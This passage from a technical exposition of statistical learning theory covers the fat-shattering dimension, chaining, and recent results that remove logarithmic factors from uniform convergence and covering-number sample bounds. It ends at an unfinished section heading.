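For ERM the losses have to converge, and we already know how to turn a cover of the forecasts into a cover of the losses. Suppose we want excess risk at most ε under squared loss. The average losses must then be within ε/2 of their expectations, which calls for a cover of the loss class of radius ε/12. A cover of the forecasts of radius ε/24 provides it, and the size of that cover depends on the dimension at scale ε/48. The sample size is therefore

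m = O( (1/ε²)·( d·ln²(d/ε) + ln(1/δ) ) ), with d = fat_{ε/48}(F).

For ε = 0.1 on the forecaster's scale, d counts patterns with a gap of about a tenth of a degree. Under absolute loss, the scale is ε/24, or about two tenths of a degree. In both cases, ERM learns F agnostically if the dimension is finite at every scale. *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions* (2026) takes the same approach with the fat Natarajan dimension. If that dimension is finite at scale γ, the average losses converge to within a constant multiple of γ, and the class is learnable to within a larger multiple.

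When the fat-shattering dimension is infinite at some scale, no other learner can succeed either, at least for *probabilistic concepts* under squared loss. These are functions like c(x) in the rain example, which give the probability of the label 1. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved that a class of probabilistic concepts is learnable under squared loss exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. Kearns and Schapire had studied the question earlier and left one direction of this equivalence open.

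The condition is necessary by a counting argument. Suppose F γ-shatters d points with thresholds rᵢ. Draw the inputs uniformly from these points, choose a subset E of them, and let each label be 1 with probability f_E(xᵢ) and 0 otherwise, where f_E is the function in F that shattering provides for E. The learner's output h gives a guess at E if we put the i-th point in E whenever h(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ. Wherever the guess is wrong, h and f_E lie on opposite sides of the threshold and differ by at least γ/2. Under squared loss, the excess risk of h is its mean squared distance from f_E, so it is at least γ²/16 if a quarter of the guesses are wrong.

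For most subsets E, the learner makes at least d/4 errors. Once the sample inputs and any random numbers the learner uses are fixed, there are only 2ᵐ possible strings of labels, so the learner can make at most 2ᵐ different guesses at E. Each guess has fewer than d/4 errors for at most 2^{0.812d} of the 2^d subsets. The learner can therefore make fewer than d/4 errors on at most a fraction 2^{m − 0.188d} of the subsets. With 100 shattered points and 10 examples, that is about 0.2%. If the dimension is infinite, we can make d as large as we like for any m, so no sample size guarantees an excess risk below γ²/16.

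Replacing the quarter with a fraction just below a half raises this limit to nearly γ²/8, the value that Alon, Ben-David and colleagues give for points with a common threshold. The limit can't be raised above γ²/4 in general, because the constant forecast ½ always has excess risk γ²/4 for the class of all functions with values ½ − γ/2 and ½ + γ/2.

Labels of 0 and 1 are a special case of labels in [0,1], so finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale is also necessary for agnostic regression under squared loss. So if any procedure learns F agnostically under this loss, ERM does too, although another procedure may need fewer examples.

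Bartlett and colleagues proved the corresponding characterisation for absolute loss. The counting argument again shows why a finite dimension is necessary, if we replace the random labels with the values of f_E rounded to a fixed grid. With k possible labels, the learner can make at most kᵐ different guesses, which is negligible compared with the number of subsets when d is large enough. If rounding moves each value by at most β, f_E has risk at most β. The learner's loss is at least γ/2 − β at each point where it guesses wrong, so guessing wrong on a quarter of the points gives an excess risk of at least γ/8 − 5β/4, which is positive for a fine enough grid.

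The rounding is essential because an exact real number can carry unlimited information. For each finite set E of positive integers, choose a different number c(E) in [0,1), and let f_E(x) be ½ + c(E)/4 for x in E and c(E)/4 for every other x. These functions shatter every finite set of integers at scale ¼, so the class does not converge uniformly. Yet if the labels are exact values of some f_E, a single example determines c(E) and therefore the whole function. Noise in the labels prevents this, and Bartlett and colleagues proved that learning from noisy values, unlike learning from exact ones, requires a finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale.

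## Where the logarithmic factors come from and how they were removed

The sample bounds proved so far for real-valued classes multiply the dimension by a logarithmic factor, which is ln(1/ε) for the pseudo-dimension and ln²(d/ε) for the fat-shattering dimension. The optimal bound for binary classes has no such factor. Chaining, a more efficient way of using covers, removes it for real-valued classes too.

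### Two different logarithms

The sample size and the metric entropy each contain a logarithmic factor, and in a proof that uses a union bound over one cover, the factor in the entropy produces the one in the sample size. The generalised Sauer lemma bounds the entropy on n points by a multiple of ln² n. The union bound needs a sample size m of order at least H/ε², where H is the entropy on about m points. If H grows like d·ln² m, then m appears on both sides, and solving for it turns ln² m into ln²(d/ε).

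But the growth of the entropy with n depends on how we measure distance. Take the class of functions that equal 1 at one positive integer and 0 at all the others. On n different integers these functions have n + 1 different restrictions, including the zero function, and any two of them differ by 1 somewhere. A cover that must be accurate to within less than ½ at every point therefore needs n + 1 functions, and the entropy grows like ln n. Now measure distance by the root mean square difference over the points,

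‖f − g‖ = √( (1/n)·Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ).

At most 1/t² integers can each make up a fraction t² or more of the points. The functions for those integers, together with the zero function, form a cover of radius t. The entropy is therefore at most ln(1 + 1/t²) for every n.

Root mean square distance is enough, because the sample averages of two functions never differ by more than this distance. Let N(t) be the covering number at radius t in this distance. Using these covers removes the log n factor, but a union bound still requires a radius proportional to ε, so the ln(1/ε) factor remains.

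### Why one cover costs a logarithm

Suppose that N(t) ≤ (1/t)^d on every sample, which is roughly true for a class of pseudo-dimension d. A cover of radius ε then has at most (1/ε)^d functions. Taking a union bound over them, as in the proof for the pseudo-dimension, requires m of order d·ln(1/ε)/ε².

This is wasteful because the union bound doesn't account for how close the functions in a fine cover are to each other. With d = 10, the cover of radius 1/128 has 2⁷⁰ functions and the cover of radius 1/256 has 2⁸⁰, about a thousand times as many. But each function in the finer cover is only a small correction to a function in the coarser one. Suppose we attach random signs to the m sample points, as in the definition of Rademacher complexity. If f and g are a distance r apart, the signed average of f − g has standard deviation r/√m. Small corrections therefore have small deviations, so a union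 bound over many of them can still be small.

### Chaining

Chaining applies a union bound at each radius to the corrections alone. It needs a bound for finite sets that takes the size of the functions into account. Let V be a finite set of N functions, each with root mean square at most R on the sample. Massart's lemma, which Alon and colleagues use in their account of chaining, says that

Rad(V) ≤ R·√(2·ln N / m).

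To prove it, write S(v) = Σᵢ σᵢv(xᵢ). For every λ > 0, the expectation of exp(λS(v)) is at most exp(λ²mR²/2). The exponential of the largest λS(v) is at most the sum of all N exponentials, so by Jensen's inequality

λ·E[max S(v)] ≤ ln N + λ²mR²/2.

Choosing λ = √(2·ln N/m)/R and dividing by λm proves the lemma.

Now let F be a class with values in [0,1]. For each j = 0, 1, 2, …, take a smallest cover of F with radius 2⁻ʲ. The zero function alone is enough at j = 0. For f in F, let f_j be a function in the j-th cover within 2⁻ʲ of f. Then, for any k,

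f = (f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (f_k − f_{k−1}) + (f − f_k).

By the triangle inequality, the j-th correction f_j − f_{j−1} has size at most 2⁻ʲ + 2⁻⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ = 3·2⁻ʲ. There are at most N(2⁻ʲ)² possible corrections at this level, since each is a difference between members of two covers. Massart's lemma bounds their Rademacher complexity by 6·2⁻ʲ·√(ln N(2⁻ʲ)/m). The last term, f − f_k, adds at most 2⁻ᵏ. Altogether,

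Rad(F) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ + (6/√m)·Σⱼ 2⁻ʲ·√(ln N(2⁻ʲ)), with j running from 1 to k.

Since N(t) never rises with t, each term of the sum is at most twice the integral of √(ln N(t)) from 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ to 2⁻ʲ. Letting k grow without limit gives *Dudley's integral*:

Rad(F) ≤ (12/√m)·∫₀^{1/2} √(ln N(t)) dt.

If N(t) ≤ (1/t)^d, the integral is at most that of √(d·ln(1/t)) from 0 to 1. Substituting t = e⁻ᵘ gives

∫₀¹ √(d·ln(1/t)) dt = √d·∫₀^∞ √u·e⁻ᵘ du = (√π/2)·√d ≈ 0.886·√d.

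The logarithm has integrated to a constant. Rad(F) is therefore of order √(d/m), which falls to ε once m is of order d/ε². The sum over the covers shows where the logarithm went:

| Radius of the cover | Size of the cover for d = 10 | Share of the sum, 2⁻ʲ·√(j·ln 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2¹⁰ | 0.416 |
| 1/4 | 2²⁰ | 0.294 |
| 1/8 | 2³⁰ | 0.180 |
| 1/16 | 2⁴⁰ | 0.104 |
| 1/32 | 2⁵⁰ | 0.058 |
| 1/256 | 2⁸⁰ | 0.009 |

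The terms for all radii add up to about 1.12, and the three coarsest covers contribute almost four fifths of that. The cover of radius 1/256 is very large, but it contributes less than 1% of the total because its corrections are small.

We can also stop at a cutoff radius α and use no finer covers. This adds 4α to the bound in the form that Alon and colleagues quote. The factor of 4 is harmless when α is a small fraction of ε, but it matters for a class whose dimension is infinite below some fixed scale.

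### Covers that do not depend on the number of points

The bound that chaining gives depends on the size of the covers used. For binary classes, the squared distance between two functions is the fraction of points where they disagree. Richard Dudley proved in 1978 that a class of VC dimension d has covers whose size depends on d and the radius but not on n. In 1995 David Haussler improved the bound on their size to (C/r)^d, where r is the fraction of points on which a function may disagree with the nearest element of the cover and C is a universal constant. Alon and colleagues credit the optimal binary sample bound to these two results together with Michel Talagrand's work on empirical processes.

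Real-valued classes took longer, because their shattered sets can have small gaps. Talagrand proved in 1992 that, under mild regularity conditions, the entropy at radius t is at most a multiple of d·ln^M(2/t), where M is an unspecified constant and d is the fat-shattering dimension at a scale proportional to t. Mendelson and Vershynin, in *Entropy and the Combinatorial Dimension*, removed the conditions and lowered M to 1, the best possible value. For every class of functions bounded by 1 and every distribution of points,

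N(t) ≤ (2/t)^{K·fat_ct(F)} for 0 < t < 1,

where K and c are universal constants.

The proof starts from M functions, every two of them more than t apart. Two functions drawn at random from this set have an expected squared distance of at least t²/2, so at some point in the domain the functions' M values have a standard deviation of at least t/2. We can then pick out two groups of functions whose values at that point are separated by a gap of t/6. For some β ≤ ½, one group contains at least a share 1 − β of the functions and the other at least β/2. Because √(1 − β) + √(β/2) ≥ 1, repeatedly splitting each group produces a tree with at least √M final groups.

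After rounding the values to a grid, each split creates new shattered sets by the same doubling idea as in the generalised Sauer lemma. The number of pairs of a shattered set and its thresholds is therefore at least √M. If the class shatters no set of more than d points, there are at most about (Cn/(td))^d such pairs, so

√M ≤ (Cn/(td))^d.

This bound grows like n^{O(d)}, whereas the generalised Sauer lemma gave n^{O(d log n)}. The lemma's proof must allow for pairs of functions that differ at only one point, so it loses a factor of n each time it needs a point that separates many pairs. When functions are far apart in root mean square, there is always a single point that separates many of them.

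The number of points still has to go. A random selection of about (ln M)/t² points keeps all M functions apart, with a slightly smaller separation. Putting this number in place of n gives

ln M ≤ 2d·ln(C·ln M/(t³d)),

from which ln M is at most a multiple of d·ln(2/t).

The logarithm in this entropy bound cannot be removed. The class of all functions from d points to [0,1] has dimension d at every scale up to 1. A comparison of volumes shows that a cover of this class with radius t needs at least (1/(4.2t))^d functions, so the entropy grows like d·ln(1/t). Attias and Kontorovich also report an example by Vershynin that shows the bound is tight. Chaining nevertheless removes the logarithm from the sample size.

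### A sample bound without the logarithm

Before 2023, the best bound in general use for the fat-shattering dimension came from a 1995 paper by Peter Bartlett and Philip Long. For values in [0,1] and in the total-gap convention, its sample size is of order

(1/ε²)·( fat_{2ε/5}(F)·ln²(1/ε) + ln(1/δ) ).

Roberto Colomboni, Emmanuel Esposito and Andrea Paudice removed the squared logarithm in *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension*, which appeared in 2023 and in a journal in 2025. They proved that there are universal constants C and c such that, with probability at least 1−δ, every function in F has a sample average within ε of its expectation once

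m ≥ (C/ε²)·( fat_cε(F) + ln(1/δ) ),

provided that the dimension on the right is finite. No bound of this form can depend better on ε and δ, since for binary classes it already matches the optimal worst-case rate.

Their proof begins like the one for the pseudo-dimension, with a second sample and random swaps. It then shows in four steps that the randomly signed difference D(f) from that proof is unlikely to exceed ε/2 in absolute value for any f in F.

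We thin F by choosing functions that are pairwise more than ε/8 apart until no more can be added. The chosen functions form a cover of radius ε/8. Replacing f by the nearest of them changes D(f) by at most ε/4, so it suffices to keep |D| below ε/4 on this finite set.

Each chosen function can be written as a chain, a sum of corrections from covers of radius 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The chain stops after ⌊log₂(1/ε)⌋ + 4 corrections, or 8 for ε = 0.05. At that radius no two chosen functions are close enough to share a representative, so the cover contains all of them and the sum equals the function exactly.

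*Dividing the error.* The corrections at level j may contribute at most

ε_j = 2⁻ʲ·√(j+1)·ε/11.

These allowances add up to less than ε/4. They shrink a little more slowly than the corrections themselves, whose size is proportional to 2⁻ʲ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single correction at level j exceeds its allowance with probability at most

2·exp(−(j+1)·ε²m/3,872).

The covering bound limits the logarithm of the number of corrections at level j to a constant multiple of (j+1)·d, where d is the dimension at the finest scale. The exponent in Hoeffding's bound also grows in proportion to j+1. Once m exceeds a constant multiple of d/ε², each level therefore adds at most half as much failure probability as the level before it. The total failure probability is then at most twice the first term, regardless of the number of levels, which is about log₂(1/ε).

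For the covering bound, Colomboni and colleagues rely on a 2006 paper by Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin, *Combinatorics of random processes and sections of convex bodies*. The older theorem of Mendelson and Vershynin would serve as well, so the ingredients had been available for twenty years. Golowich (2021), in *Differentially Private Nonparametric Regression Under a Growth Condition*, came very close. He states a bound that contains the integral

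∫_η¹ √(fat_ct(F)·ln(1/t)) dt,

then simplifies it by replacing the integrand with its largest value, √(fat_cη(F)·ln(1/η)). This brings ln(1/η) back into the sample size. If we replace only the dimension by its largest value and leave the logarithm under the integral, the result is at most 0.886·√(fat_cη(F)), with no logarithm.

The table lists these bounds in order and omits constant factors. In the sample-size bounds, d is the VC dimension or the fat-shattering dimension at the scale shown.

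| Year | Source | Class | What the result bounds | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Vapnik and Chervonenkis | Binary | Sample size | (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
| 1978–1995 | Dudley, Haussler, Talagrand | Binary | Sample size | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
| 1995 | Bartlett and Long | Real, scale 2ε/5 | Sample size | (d·ln²(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
| 1997 | Alon, Ben-David and colleagues | Real, scale ε/12 | Sample size | (d·ln²(d/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
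| 2003 | Mendelson and Vershynin | Real, scale ct | Entropy, root mean square distance | d·ln(2/t) |
| 2006 | Rudelson and Vershynin | Real, scale cρt | Entropy, largest difference over n points | d·ln(n/(dt))·ln^ρ(n/d), for any ρ between 0 and 1 |
| 2023 | Colomboni and colleagues | Real, scale cε | Sample size | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |

### The pseudo-dimension bound loses its logarithm too

The fat-shattering dimension never exceeds the pseudo-dimension, so the theorem of 2023 immediately gives a sample size of order

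(1/ε²)·( Pdim(F) + ln(1/δ) )

for classes with values in [0,1]. For values in [0, H], we multiply by H².

For the pseudo-dimension we can also work out the constants. The earlier proof showed that a class of pseudo-dimension d has a cover of radius α, measured by the average difference, with logarithm at most 2d·ln(4/α). Functions in [0,1] satisfy (f − g)² ≤ |f − g|, so a cover of radius t² in average difference is also a cover of radius t in root mean square. Hence ln N(t) ≤ 4d·ln(2/t), and Dudley's integral gives

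Rad(F) ≤ (12/√m)·∫₀^{1/2} √(4d·ln(2/t)) dt < 18.25·√(d/m).

The expected largest deviation in either direction is at most twice the Rademacher complexity. Adding the usual concentration term, we find that all sample averages are within ε of their expectations, with probability at least 1−δ, once

m ≥ (1/ε²)·( 36.5·√d + √(ln(2/δ)/2) )².

The same argument covers ERM, because by the contraction inequality passing from forecasts to absolute or squared losses changes only the constants.

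Recent papers still quote the older form. In *Learning accurate and interpretable decision trees*, Balcan and Sharma (2024) state the pseudo-dimension bound with the factor ln(H/ε), citing Anthony and Bartlett's 1999 textbook. The sample size in their theorem on choosing a splitting rule has no ln(1/ε) factor. The bound they quote would add one, but the bound without the logarithm justifies the theorem as stated.

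### What the logarithm is worth in examples

Suppose we set every constant to 1, including the constant in the scale, and take d = 10 and δ = 0.01. The three forms of the bound then give these sample sizes:

| Factor multiplying d | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,840 | 14.6 million |
| ln(1/ε) | 13,800 | 73.7 million |
| ln²(1/ε) | 37,700 | 482 million |

At ε = 0.05, removing a single logarithm reduces the sample size by a factor of 2.4, and removing the squared logarithm reduces it by a factor of 6.5. But no theorem guarantees these numbers, and the true constants can easily reverse the order of the bounds.

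The pseudo-dimension bounds show this, since we know the constants in both. For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula from a single cover requires about 1.73 million examples, while the formula from chaining requires about 5.5 million. Chaining introduces a constant factor by splitting the error among many levels, and at this accuracy that factor is larger than the logarithm it removes. For the same d and δ, the chaining formula gives the smaller bound only when ε is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Better constants would change this threshold, but a forecaster with a fixed target accuracy should compute both bounds and use the smaller.

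We cannot make this comparison for the fat-shattering theorem because Colomboni and colleagues did not try to estimate C and c. Their proof multiplies the confidence term by 3,872, so at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 that term alone comes to 7.1 million examples, and the dimension term adds to this. For one fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality gives 1,060 examples at the same ε and δ.

The constant c inside the dimension can matter even more. For the functions on the positive integers with upper limit 1/log₂(x + 1), halving the scale from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the dimension by about a thousand, so halving c can raise the bound far more than any logarithm in the table. When the pseudo-dimension is finite, c has no such effect, because the dimension stops growing as the scale shrinks. The theorem without the logarithm is best read as a statement about how the sample size grows as ε falls.

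### log n or log² n?

The other logarithm concerns covers that must be accurate at every one of n points. In 1997 Alon, Ben-David and colleagues bounded the entropy of these covers by a multiple of log² n and asked whether log² n could be reduced to log n. In 2006 Rudelson and Vershynin reduced it to log^{1+ρ} n for any ρ > 0, but the radius in their bound grows like 1/ρ, so the exponent stays above 1 at any fixed radius.

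Aiyer and colleagues answered most of the question in May 2026. The answer depends on how the radius r of the cover compares with the critical scale γ*, above which the fat-shattering dimension is finite:

| Radius r | Growth of the entropy with n | Can it be improved? |
|---|---|---|
| Below γ*/2 | Proportional to n | No, for any class |
| Between γ*/2 and γ* | At most log² n | Not in general, except for lower-order terms |
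| From γ* to 2γ* | At most log² n | Open |
| Above 2γ* | At most log n | Not in general |

At r = γ*/2 exactly, the growth of the entropy depends on the class. A single function covers one class at this radius, while another class has entropy at least of order n/log n.

A class that converges uniformly has γ* = 0, so only the last row applies. Its entropy grows no faster than log n at every positive radius, as was hoped in 1997. Log n growth is sometimes unavoidable, for example in the class of functions that equal 1 at a single integer and 0 elsewhere.

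The upper bound of log n comes from *sample compression*, which means approximately recovering a function from its values at a few points. Let f be any function in F and suppose, for simplicity, that values lie on a fine grid. Uniform convergence ensures that, for any distribution over the n points, ERM on some small sample labelled by f returns a function close to f on average. By the minimax theorem, a random mixture of such functions is then close to f at every point. The dual class, in which inputs and functions swap roles, also converges uniformly, so averaging a fixed number of functions from the mixture is enough to approximate f at every point. Each of these two approximations adds an error slightly above γ*, so the argument works only for a radius above 2γ*. So k labelled points determine an approximation to f, where k does not depend on n. With b possible values at each point, there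 are at most (bn)^k approximations, so the entropy is at most k·ln(bn).

However, k can be very large. Its bound is of order fat_γ(F)·fat_γ(F*)/ε⁴ times the sixth power of a logarithm, where F* is the dual class and ε is the extra error. Suppose both dimensions are 10, ε = 0.1 and the unstated constants are 1. The bound on k is then a million before the logarithmic factor is included, while the log² n bound of Aiyer and colleagues has a coefficient of only a few hundred. The log² n bound is therefore the smaller of the two sample bounds until n has more than a thousand digits.

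For radii below γ*, they prove that log² n can be necessary by using *partial* binary functions, which leave some inputs undefined. A class of partial functions can have VC dimension 1 and still need many ordinary binary functions to complete it, meaning that every partial function agrees with one of them wherever it is defined. On n points, the number needed can be as large as n^{(log n)^{1−o(1)}}, where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. They represent the label 1 by the value ½ + γ*, the label 0 by ½ − γ*, and an undefined label by ½. Any function within less than γ* of such a function lies on the correct side of ½ wherever the label is defined. A cover of radius below γ* therefore yields a completion of the partial class, so its entropy must grow at least like log^{2−o(1)} n. At radius γ* or above, the constant function ½ covers the whole class, so a lower bound between γ* and 2γ* would need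 a different class.

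## What a finite dimension at a single scale guarantees

The fat-shattering bounds so far reach accuracy ε by using the dimension at a smaller scale, such as ε/12 or cε. Suppose instead that we know the dimension only at one scale γ, where it is finite. The class may then contain arbitrary fluctuations just below γ. If it does, the shattered-set argument shows that no sample size brings every average much closer than γ to its expectation. The best general guarantee we can hope for is a deviation of at most γ + ε, where more data reduce ε but not γ.

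A class has *γ-uniform convergence* if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size at which, whatever the distribution, the sample averages of all functions in the class are within γ + ε of their expectations with probability at least 1−δ. A class is *α-learnable* if some learner achieves an excess risk of at most α + ε under absolute loss, again with probability at least 1−δ and at a sample size that depends only on ε and δ, not on the distribution.

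### From a constant factor to the exact scale

The 1997 theorem on uniform convergence used the dimension at scale ε/12, so a finite fat_γ gave a deviation of 12γ. Bartlett and Long (2023) lowered this to any deviation above 2γ in *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, a 1998 article that they reposted with a correction. For agnostic learning, they showed that a finite fat_γ is enough to achieve any excess risk above γ. They also proved that γ-uniform convergence and γ/2-learnability both require a finite dimension at every scale above γ. The necessary and sufficient conditions therefore differed by a factor of two in each case.

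A short argument shows why the limit for learning is γ/2. Suppose F γ-shatters d points with thresholds rᵢ. Toss a fair coin for each point to choose its label, 0 or 1, and draw the inputs uniformly from the d points. At a point outside the sample, every forecast between 0 and 1 has an expected loss of ½. But F contains a function that is high where the label is 1 and low where it is 0, and the expected loss of that function at the i-th point is at most

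½·(1 − rᵢ − γ/2) + ½·(rᵢ − γ/2) = ½ − γ/2.

With m examples, the learner's expected excess risk is therefore at least γ/2 − m/(2d), which approaches γ/2 as d grows.

Long (2001), in *On Agnostic Learning with {0, *, 1}-Valued and Real-Valued Hypotheses*, removed the factor of two for learning. The corresponding result for uniform convergence came in May 2026, when Aiyer and colleagues proved that the following are equivalent for every bounded class F and every γ > 0:

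- F has γ-uniform convergence.
- F is γ/2-learnable.
- fat_γ′(F) is finite for every γ′ > γ.

Their sample sizes still contained logarithmic factors. In October 2026 Noga Alon, Steve Hanneke, Shay Moran and Tom Waknine removed them for uniform convergence. If F has values in [0,1] and d = fat_γ(F) is finite for some γ between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1−δ every sample average is within γ + ε of its expectation once

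m ≥ C·(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where C is a universal constant. Up to that constant, this is the optimal sample size for binary classes, and Alon and colleagues also proved that no bound based only on d can improve on it in general.

| Year | Source | Deviation of averages | Excess risk, absolute loss | Order of the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Alon, Ben-David and colleagues | 12γ | 24γ | d/ε², with logarithms |
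| 1998 | Bartlett and Long | 2γ + ε | γ + ε | d/ε², with logarithms |
| 2001 | Long | – | γ/2 + ε | d/ε³, with logarithms |
| 2023 | Colomboni and colleagues | Cγ + ε | – | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
| May 2026 | Aiyer and colleagues | γ + ε | γ/2 + ε | d/ε², with logarithms |
| October 2026 | Alon, Hanneke and colleagues | γ + ε | – | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |

The new theorem also helps when the dimension is finite at every scale. To reach a total deviation of ε, we can apply it at scale cε for any c < 1 and leave (1 − c)ε for the part that shrinks with more data. The sample size is then at most

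C·(fat_cε(F) + ln(1/δ)) / ((1 − c)²ε²).

Colomboni and colleagues had proved a bound of this form only for some small, unspecified c. The choice of c can make a large difference. For the functions on the positive integers with upper limit 1/log₂(x + 1), at ε = 0.1, the dimension is about a million for c = ½ and 5,791 for c = 0.8. After division by (1 − c)², the dimension term is still about 29 times smaller for c = 0.8 than for c = ½.

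### Why packing loses a factor of two

In the proof by symmetrisation, replacing a function by a member of a cover of radius r can shift each of two sample averages by r, and so change their difference by 2r. A deviation close to γ therefore requires covers of radius close to γ/2. Older proofs obtained their covers from packings, which are largest sets of functions separated by a given distance. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ limits the size of a packing only if its functions are at least about γ apart. The resulting cover has radius γ, which gives a deviation of 2γ.

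The class of all functions from n points to the open interval (0, γ) shows that a better packing bound cannot solve this. Its dimension at scale γ is 0, and the constant γ/2 alone covers it at radius γ/2. But the class contains 2ⁿ functions whose values are all close to 0 or γ, and any two of these differ by almost γ at some point. Root mean square distance does not help enough either, because exponentially many of these functions differ from each other at nearly half the points, which puts them about 0.7γ apart. To reach radius γ/2, we have to build the cover directly, using functions that need not belong to F.

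### Partial functions and their completions

Aiyer and colleagues build such a cover by starting with a crude one and repeatedly correcting it. Suppose that a function g is within ρ of every function in some part of F at each of n points, where ρ > γ/2. For each f in that part, we record only where f is far from g:

p_f(x) = +1 if f(x) − g(x) ≥ γ/2,
p_f(x) = −1 if f(x) − g(x) ≤ −γ/2,

and p_f(x) is undefined otherwise. This is a partial binary function, of the kind that gave the log² n lower bound on entropy. A class of partial functions shatters a set if it produces every pattern of +1 and −1 there using functions that are defined on the whole set. If the functions p_f shatter some points, then F γ-shatters the same points with thresholds g(x), so their VC dimension is at most d.

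Alon, Hanneke, Ron Holzman and Moran had already proved that a partial class of VC dimension d on n points can be completed by n^{O(d log n)} ordinary functions with values ±1.

Let h be the function in the completion that agrees with p_f wherever p_f is defined. Where h(x) = +1, the difference f(x) − g(x) lies between −γ/2 and ρ, so we raise g(x) by (ρ − γ/2)/2 to centre it in the possible range for f(x). Where h(x) = −1, we lower g(x) by the same amount. The new function is within (ρ + γ/2)/2 of f at every point, so the amount by which the radius exceeds γ/2 has halved.

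For the forecaster with γ = 0.1, the constant forecast of 15 °C is within 25 °C of every other forecast. Successive rounds reduce this radius to 13.75, 8.13, 5.31, 3.91, 3.20 and 2.85 °C, approaching the limit of 2.5 °C. Each round replaces every g with one corrected function for each h, which multiplies the size of the cover by n^{O(d log n)}. About log₂(1/ε) rounds bring the radius down to γ/2 + ε, and the entropy is then O(d·ln(1/ε)·ln² n). Because the entropy grows more slowly than n, a union bound proves γ-uniform convergence, with logarithmic factors in the sample size bound.

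Bartlett and Long used partial functions in 1998 to predict exact, noise-free values of a function f in F. For each threshold r on a fine grid, a binary learner predicts whether f(x) is above r, ignoring examples whose values lie within γ/2 of r. The forecast of f(x) is the fraction of thresholds for which the learner predicts "above". After m − 1 examples, its expected absolute error is at most V_γ(F)/m + γ/2, where V_γ is the common-threshold dimension.

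Their original method used a binary search over thresholds, but Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues found a flaw in the proof. The guarantee for each binary learner holds when the threshold is fixed before the points are drawn, but the search used the new input to choose later thresholds. The corrected method uses every threshold in the grid, and the V_γ(F)/m term in its bound is half the corresponding term in the original.

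### Covers that do not grow with the number of points

To remove the logarithms by chaining, we need covers whose size does not depend on n. Exact completions cannot provide them, but Alon and colleagues showed that approximate completions can. These may disagree with p_f at a fraction η of the n points, counting only the points where p_f is defined. For η ≤ ½, an approximate completion needs at most

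(1/η)^{c·d·ln(1/η)}

functions, where c is a universal constant.

Their proof starts from a learner that approximately recovers a partial function p from its labels on a random sample. Since p is unknown, the labels have to be guessed. The learner needs about (d/η)·ln²(1/η) examples, and guessing all their labels correctly is far too unlikely, so Alon and colleagues first show that the labels at O(d·ln(1/η)) of the sample points are enough to reconstruct an approximation. Drawing the sample and guessing only which points these are and what their labels are produces a random function that approximates any given p with probability at least q, where ln(1/q) is of order d·ln²(1/η).

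The last step is to turn the random function into a finite list. Drawing functions until every p has a good approximation might take about (1/q)·ln M draws for M partial functions, and ln M can grow in proportion to n. A theorem of Romain Bourneuf, Pierre Charbit and Stéphan Thomassé avoids the dependence on M by allowing a slightly larger error. If, for each p, the random function has error at most η/2 with probability q, then some list of order (1/(η²q))·ln(1/q) functions contains, for every p, one with error at most η.

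The halving procedure works with approximate completions too. At a small fraction of the points the correction may go in the wrong direction, but all values are bounded, so those points contribute little to the root mean square distance. For every number of points n, the covering number in that distance satisfies

ln N(γ/2 + ε) ≤ C·d·ln³(e/ε).

Two of the three logarithms come from the size of the completions and the third from the number of rounds.

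### Aligning the covers

Ordinary chaining would lose the improvement in radius. If it stops at radius α, the version quoted earlier adds 4α to the bound on the Rademacher complexity. With α = γ/2 this is 2γ, which symmetrisation doubles to 4γ. The loss arises partly because a function's representatives in covers of radius R and r may be as far as R + r apart. As both radii approach α, this bound on the size of the corrections approaches 2α instead of zero.

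Alon and colleagues solve this by moving each new representative towards the previous one. A lemma about two balls in Euclidean space bounds how far apart consecutive representatives need to be. Let R > r, and let A be the intersection of the ball of radius R around y with the ball of radius r around x. Then A is contained in a ball of radius r whose centre z is within √(R² − r²) of y.

To prove it, place y at the origin. If x is within √(R² − r²) of y, let z = x. Otherwise, let z be the point on the segment from y to x at that distance from y. For any a in A, there are two cases, depending on the inner product of z and a − z.

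- If it is at most 0, then moving the centre from z on to x only takes it further from a, so ‖a − z‖ ≤ ‖a − x‖ ≤ r.
- If it is positive, then ‖a‖² ≥ ‖z‖² + ‖a − z‖². Since ‖a‖ ≤ R and ‖z‖² = R² − r², again ‖a − z‖ ≤ r.

For R = 0.06 and r = 0.055, the triangle inequality bounds the distance between the two representatives by 0.115, while the lemma bounds it by 0.024. The new representative still approximates the function to within r. Alon and colleagues say that ChatGPT provided this lemma and suggested applying net theorems to random functions. They revised and verified the arguments.

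The new centre depends on the previous one, so aligning the covers makes them larger. At level i there may be as many representatives as the product of the sizes of the first i covers. With radii α + 4⁻ⁱ, however, the corrections at level i have size at most 4·2⁻ⁱ, and they shrink fast enough that the extra representatives change only a constant. The result, for m sample points, is

Rad(F) ≤ α + (32/√m)·∫₀¹ √(ln N(α + t²)) dt.

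The coefficient 1 on α is the best possible. The class of all functions from the sample points to {−α, α} has Rademacher complexity α, and the zero function alone covers it at radius α.

For α = γ/2, the covering bound makes the integrand at most a constant times √d·ln^{3/2}(e/t). The integral of ln^{3/2}(e/t) from 0 to 1 is about 3.07, so

Rad(F) ≤ γ/2 + C√(d/m).

Symmetrisation doubles this to γ + 2C√(d/m), which bounds the expected value, over samples, of the largest amount by which any function's expectation exceeds its sample average. Applying the same bound to the functions −f covers deviations in the other direction. Adding the usual concentration term completes the proof.

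### Why this sample size is necessary

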